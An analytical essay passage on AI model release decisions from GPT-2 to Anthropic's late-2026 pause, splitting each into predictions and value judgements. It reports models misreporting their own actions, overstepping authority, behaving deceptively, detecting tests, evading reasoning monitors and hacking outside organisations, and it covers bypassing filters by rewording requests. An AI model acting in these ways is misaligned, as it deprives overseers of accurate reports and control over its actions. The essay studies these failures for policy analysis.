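None of these studies asked people whether to release a particular model, so they could have missed disagreements over how much risk is worth running among people who agree that an outcome is terrible. If Scott Aaronson, whose limit is 2%, discussed whether AI is dangerous with someone who would refuse at 0.01%, both would say they want humanity to survive, and a researcher would record no difference in their values.

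One exchange in the podcast study comes closer to a decision. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, which is a question of prediction, and about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms, which is a question of values. Half of their root disagreements concerned values once the subject was what to do.

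A trade-off could also show that the parties agree. One of the institute's sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That sceptic and a concerned opponent might vote the same way on a release despite very different forecasts.

### When values shape the forecast

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true or because it suits one's side. If it affects forecasts of AI risk, a dispute caused by different values can look factual. A researcher who longs for new medicines may find reasons to think a model is safe, while someone who dislikes AI companies may find the same model alarming. Both would sincerely say that a different estimate of the risk would change their minds, but evidence might not move them because they would look for flaws in it.

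Rosenberg and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why thoughtful people argued for so long and changed their estimates so little. The importance each group gave to its own peers is also consistent with it, but Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the more innocent explanation that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. The small change in estimates isn't proof of bias either, since people who have already heard most of the arguments have little reason to change their estimates when they hear them again.

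Forecasts can also influence values. Someone who comes to expect a catastrophe may start to care more about consent, which they had hardly thought about before. Interviews can't easily separate these cases because people don't reliably know their own motives. An experiment could do better by varying what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

Researchers could give several hundred people the same file of test results about an invented model and ask for the probability that criminals use it in a serious attack. Half of the people, chosen at random, would also read that profits from the model will pay for research into a childhood cancer, and the other half that the profits will go to an advertising company. Where the profits go doesn't affect what criminals can do, so both halves should give the same average. If the first half said 1% and the second said 3%, their wishes would have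 affected their forecasts.

A survey could measure values separately from forecasts by giving everyone the same forecast for an AI model, but people might quietly substitute their own. Researchers could avoid this by asking about a danger whose probability nobody disputes. For example, they could describe a dam with a known 0.1% yearly chance of bursting and ask how many lives its power supply would have to save each year to justify keeping it. If people worried about AI gave a number ten times as high as sceptics did, the two groups would probably differ in their values as well as their forecasts.

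A developer could run the first experiment on its own staff, telling half of them that their company had built the model and the other half that a rival had. If the staff consistently gave their own company's model a lower chance of causing an attack, the board would have a reason to get its estimates from someone else.

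## Release decisions taken apart premise by premise

When OpenAI or Anthropic holds back a model, it usually publishes some of its reasons. Anyone can then sort those reasons into predictions and value judgements, look for missing premises, and compare the predictions with what happened. Four such decisions between 2019 and 2026 depended on different kinds of premise.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company predicted that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and phishing messages. It also predicted benefits, such as writing assistants and better translation.

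OpenAI had a second reason. It thought AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, and it wanted to start that discussion with a real case. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The whole argument was roughly this:

1. Some people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.
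2. Other groups could copy the model, but withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give everyone time to prepare.
3. A public example would help researchers develop norms for publishing more powerful models.
4. Less abuse and better norms are worth more than what people would gain from having the full model immediately.
5. Therefore OpenAI should withhold the full model for now.

OpenAI stated the first three premises, which are predictions. It left out the fourth and gave no figure for how much abuse it expected or how much would be too much.

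Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explains that this left time between releases to study the risks and benefits. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey of people who read the models' output.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 | OpenAI's reason for releasing this version |
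|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Researchers could experiment with it |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | It was much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train one as good |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | OpenAI and its partners had studied misuse and benefits since the last release |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | It was little more convincing than the August version, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

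In November, OpenAI compared the full model with the August version, which it had released itself. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, but 0.84 higher than the May version. The August version was still the right baseline for a decision in November because OpenAI could no longer take it back, although small increases like this can add up to a large one over several releases.

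Later evidence on the first premise was mixed. By the time OpenAI released the full model, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, so the premise was right about what the model could do. But OpenAI said it had seen no actual misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

The second premise held for about six months. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-sized copy. By November other groups had published larger models. The third premise proved fairly accurate, since the AI company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases.

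The lack of a disaster after GPT-2's release doesn't show that the caution about releasing it was wrong. The full model wasn't public until November 2019, so the lack of a disaster before then is weak evidence about what it would have done. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Some people still regard GPT-2 as the first of many false alarms. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blogger at Tech Trenches mocks warnings from AI companies as a song he has been hearing since 2019.

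The period after the full release provides better evidence, but still not strong evidence. Suppose one person had put the chance of serious misuse in the first year at 20%, and another had put it at 1%. A year without serious misuse had an 80% chance of happening under the first estimate and a 99% chance under the second. After such a year, someone who had found the two estimates equally credible should favour the second by only 55% to 45%. Even a 1% chance of serious harm might have been enough to justify a nine-month delay in releasing a model that sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

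The wish to set an example also doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. But OpenAI presented the decision both as practice for later releases and as a warning about a real danger, and people who remember only the warning may pay less attention to the next one.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic restricted a model because of a much more specific danger. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

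The stated prediction was about what Mythos could do. The programme relied on two further predictions: that defenders with a head start would repair many flaws before attackers had a similar model, and that none of the selected organisations would misuse the model or let it leak. Its main value premise was that giving defenders this advantage mattered more than letting everyone else use the model immediately.

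In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

This distinction matters because attackers and defenders need different skills. A defender mainly has to find and repair flaws, while an attacker has to exploit one. That flaw need not be new, because many hospitals and small firms run software with well-known flaws they haven't repaired. Epoch AI's findings are therefore a better argument for keeping Mythos from attackers than for expecting it to help defenders, although a model that can exploit flaws can show defenders which ones to repair first.

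If other developers keep to the trend, they will have a model as good at exploiting flaws about seven months after Mythos, so the head start might last about that long. Selected organisations that repair a tenth of their remaining flaws each month would have repaired 19% after two months and 52% after seven. Whether the head start justifies withholding the model depends mostly on how fast they repair flaws, which a test of Mythos cannot measure.

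Favouring defenders also meant that Anthropic had to decide which defenders to favour. A hospital outside the programme was just as exposed as one inside it, and benefited only if a participating company made its software. Someone could accept every prediction about Mythos and still object that a private company shouldn't choose whose computers become safe first.

Anthropic did give some idea of how much it was willing to sacrifice for this. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

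On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. It had added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, but it had not decided that such models were harmless. By November it was offering Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards and rules about who may use them.

A false alarm does much less harm if the request is sent to a weaker model instead of being refused. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests about computer security are malicious, and that the safeguards catch 95% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. They then catch 950 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each malicious one. If the model refused them all, many security engineers would think the safeguards weren't worth it. If a weaker model answered them, users would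 get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the same error rates may be acceptable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model anyway. Selected organisations got it first, paying customers were due to follow within days, and OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

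Less than four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar for safety and alignment. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become worse at reliably reporting what it had done during a task and at asking the user's permission before continuing, and it sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it behaved more deceptively in tests than the earlier model.

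The effects of the two faults multiply. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 2% of tasks and fails to mention one overstep in ten. Then 0.2% of tasks contain an overstep that the user doesn't know about. If both rates double, that figure quadruples to 0.8%.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to giving up when a task became difficult, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

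Such a trade-off requires a value judgement even when the test results are clear. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the old model gives up on 100 and oversteps in 5, while the new one gives up on 40 and oversteps in 15. The new model finishes 60 more tasks but oversteps in 10 more, so it is better only if an overstep is less than six times as bad as an unfinished task. That may well be true if a typical overstep is sending an unwanted email, but it clearly isn't if a typical overstep is breaking into another company's computers.

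Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, saw no trade-off to consider. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But every car's brakes have some chance of failing, and Baronchelli also said that OpenAI's information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, his comparison supports having a firm standard but doesn't show how strict it should be.

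Carmakers also have to meet standards that they didn't write, whereas OpenAI chose the bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that the company hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and he called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Both objected to who had made the decision, not the decision itself, and could have raised the same objection if OpenAI had released the model.

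Since the reports describe the model as worse than its predecessor, the bar may have been that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one. Anyone using that bar assumes that the last model was acceptable. Whether a new model meets it also depends on which tests the company uses, and these were changing. In the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) records that by 22 September, six days before news of the cancellation, it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

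The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November gives a better idea of OpenAI's standard for release. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions.

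So OpenAI cannot have required a new model to do at least as well as the old one on every test. It may have set a minimum for each kind of behaviour, which GPT-6.2 Astra still met after getting slightly worse. Or it may have let improvements in one kind of behaviour make up for declines in another. These are different value judgements, and people outside the company can't tell which it made. The blogger at thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". That is one user's impression, but if he is right, OpenAI may have accepted a less useful model in exchange for one that kept within its limits, as Jain's remark would suggest.

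OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra also relied on a prediction that the model would behave with real users as it had in tests. The system card gives some reason to doubt this. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can detect tests could behave well during them and worse with real users.

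There is no later evidence of this kind for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never released it, so nobody will find out how often it would have overstepped its authority in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases, November 2026

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause is to last until its filters against misuse improve. Models already released, including Fable 5.2, stayed on sale.

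Most headlines were about another measure in the same announcement. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei said he might extend it if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

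The main prediction behind the release pause is that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks very small through the right choices, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is right that safeguards change the probability of harm, but the developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

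Amodei also gives his reasons for opposing a general halt to AI development. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits will be great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a halt would be desirable if every country joined it. That is a good way to look for a crux, because if Amodei said yes, his opposition would depend on a prediction about what other countries will do, and otherwise on his other two reasons.

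Anthropic hasn't stated how good the filters have to be. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a new model's help with a serious attack, and that each one who gets past the filters has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying it out. If the filters stop 99% of them, ten get through, and the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.1%. If the filters stop 99.9%, it is about 0.01%. A developer that will accept 0.05% needs filters that stop 99.5%. If Anthropic stated a figure like that, outsiders could check when the pause ought to end. For now, Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, which is Tech Trenches' complaint about the company's delays.

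Such a figure would also have to count people rather than attempts. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 differently worded requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account. A company could therefore truthfully report a 99% success rate even if most people who made 100 attempts would get past the filter.

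The public probably loses less from the pause than it did from the restriction on Mythos, because customers can still use Fable 5.2 and miss only whatever the newer models would add. In early December the pause was still too recent for much follow-up evidence to exist, and nobody outside Anthropic could compare the models it was holding back with those on sale.

### Too risky to release, too risky to build with

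Anthropic said that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, but it did not say it would stop using its unreleased models. Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied two days later. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but thinks a model should be in public use for at least 90 days before anyone uses it to build its successor. He was answering people who think the best unreleased models are already too dangerous for the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, had reported that some of the two companies' own staff thought so. To Patel, keeping such a model for internal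 research is like deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. His argument, written out, is roughly this:

1. The problems a developer must solve before it can safely release a model are a subset of those it must solve before it can safely use the model to build a successor.
2. Building a successor is the more dangerous of the two.
3. A developer that refuses to take a smaller risk with a model should not take a larger one.
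4. Therefore, if a model is too risky to release, its developer should not use it to build a successor.

Premise 1 is nearly enough to establish the conclusion on its own. If a developer hasn't solved the problems of release, and these are also problems of building a successor, then it isn't ready to do either. Premises 2 and 3 support the same conclusion without premise 1, so a critic has to answer both arguments.

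The first premise is false for some kinds of danger. Suppose a model is perfectly honest and obedient, and would design a pathogen if told to. Releasing it without excellent filters would be unsafe, because some members of the public would ask for a pathogen. The developer's own researchers could use it much more safely with weak filters, since the model has no tendency to sabotage their work and few of them, if any, want to start a pandemic. The developer can therefore consistently allow this internal use while refusing to release the model with the same filters.

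Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon would also miss a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model. This doesn't quite follow. Public filters must judge requests from strangers in seconds, while a company can record everything its own agents do and spend days checking the records, though there would be a lot to check. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's figures from a leaked investors' letter, according to which about a third of all Claude use takes place inside Anthropic, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026.

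Recent incidents also support Patel's view that a model can be dangerous before its release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from the summer. In July, for example, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

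The first premise is much more plausible when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done and exceeded its authority, and a company would not want either fault in a model building its successor. The pit bull comparison fits this case well, because the danger in a pit bull also comes from the animal itself. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against using GPT-6.1 Astra for research than against the Anthropic pause he was writing about, which depends on filters against misuse by people.

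The second premise is a prediction. Patel's reason is that the successor will be able to do everything the current model can and more, so its hidden flaws would be worse. That is convincing if AI systems do most of the work of designing the successor without people checking that work. It is less convincing if an engineer asks the model to tidy up some training code. The premise needs to include how much of the work the model would do.

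The third premise is a value premise, and it leaves out benefits. People refuse to leave a pit bull with a baby partly because doing so has no benefit. Suppose that releasing a model adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster, while using it to build a successor adds 1%. The public already has a model almost as good, so release brings little benefit and has a break-even probability of 0.2%. The successor might help to cure diseases, so building it has a break-even probability of 2%. A developer that maximises expected value will therefore refuse the smaller risk and take the larger one without contradicting itself.

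Someone who thinks strangers have a right not to face serious danger without their consent could still accept premise 3. The strangers never agreed to either risk, and the risk from a secret model is harder for them to discover.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that developers should release their models. A developer could satisfy it by neither releasing a model nor using it for research. Patel needs further premises to justify the 90 days of public use. He predicts that public use would reveal problems with alignment, alert governments to what AI can do, keep power from concentrating in one company and weaken the race between developers. Without such a rule, he thinks, the leading companies will gradually stop releasing their best models, because doing so takes a lot of work and brings them less than faster research would.

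AdamYedidia finds most of this persuasive but doubts that a trouble-free public release would show that a model is safe for building its successor. The doubt is reasonable. Patel says it might be sensible for the public versions to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. But then 90 days of public use would provide little evidence about how the model behaves when doing that research. The rule would also give a developer impatient to start on the next model a strong reason to decide that its filters were good enough.

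The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had made a related argument in June, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). He said that a company that has the best model and wants to slow AI self-improvement should prevent its own staff from using that model. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He was pointing out what follows from other people's values, which is a fair way to argue as long as nobody mistakes the conclusion for his own view.

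### Which premise would have reversed each decision

OpenAI's wish to set an example shaped its staged release of GPT-2. By November 2019 other groups had published larger models, so withholding the full version no longer prevented much misuse. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release. If it had cared only about misuse, it would have had little reason to hold the model back once larger ones were available. Given its doubts in February, it might have published the full model at the start.

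Anthropic's decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available in April depended on a prediction that doing so would help attackers too much. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class because it had safeguards it trusted. If it had believed in April that such safeguards were ready, it could have released Mythos then, with the same concern for defenders.

OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if its standard had been slightly lower. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet" suggests that the model came close, and OpenAI said it was better at finishing difficult tasks. A company with the same test results would have released the model if it had cared a little more about finished tasks and a little less about oversteps.

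Anthropic's pause depends on its prediction that its current filters would let too many attackers through. If tests convinced the company that the filters would not, it would have no stated reason to continue the pause. An outsider arguing for an earlier release would need to know how many attackers Anthropic considers too many.
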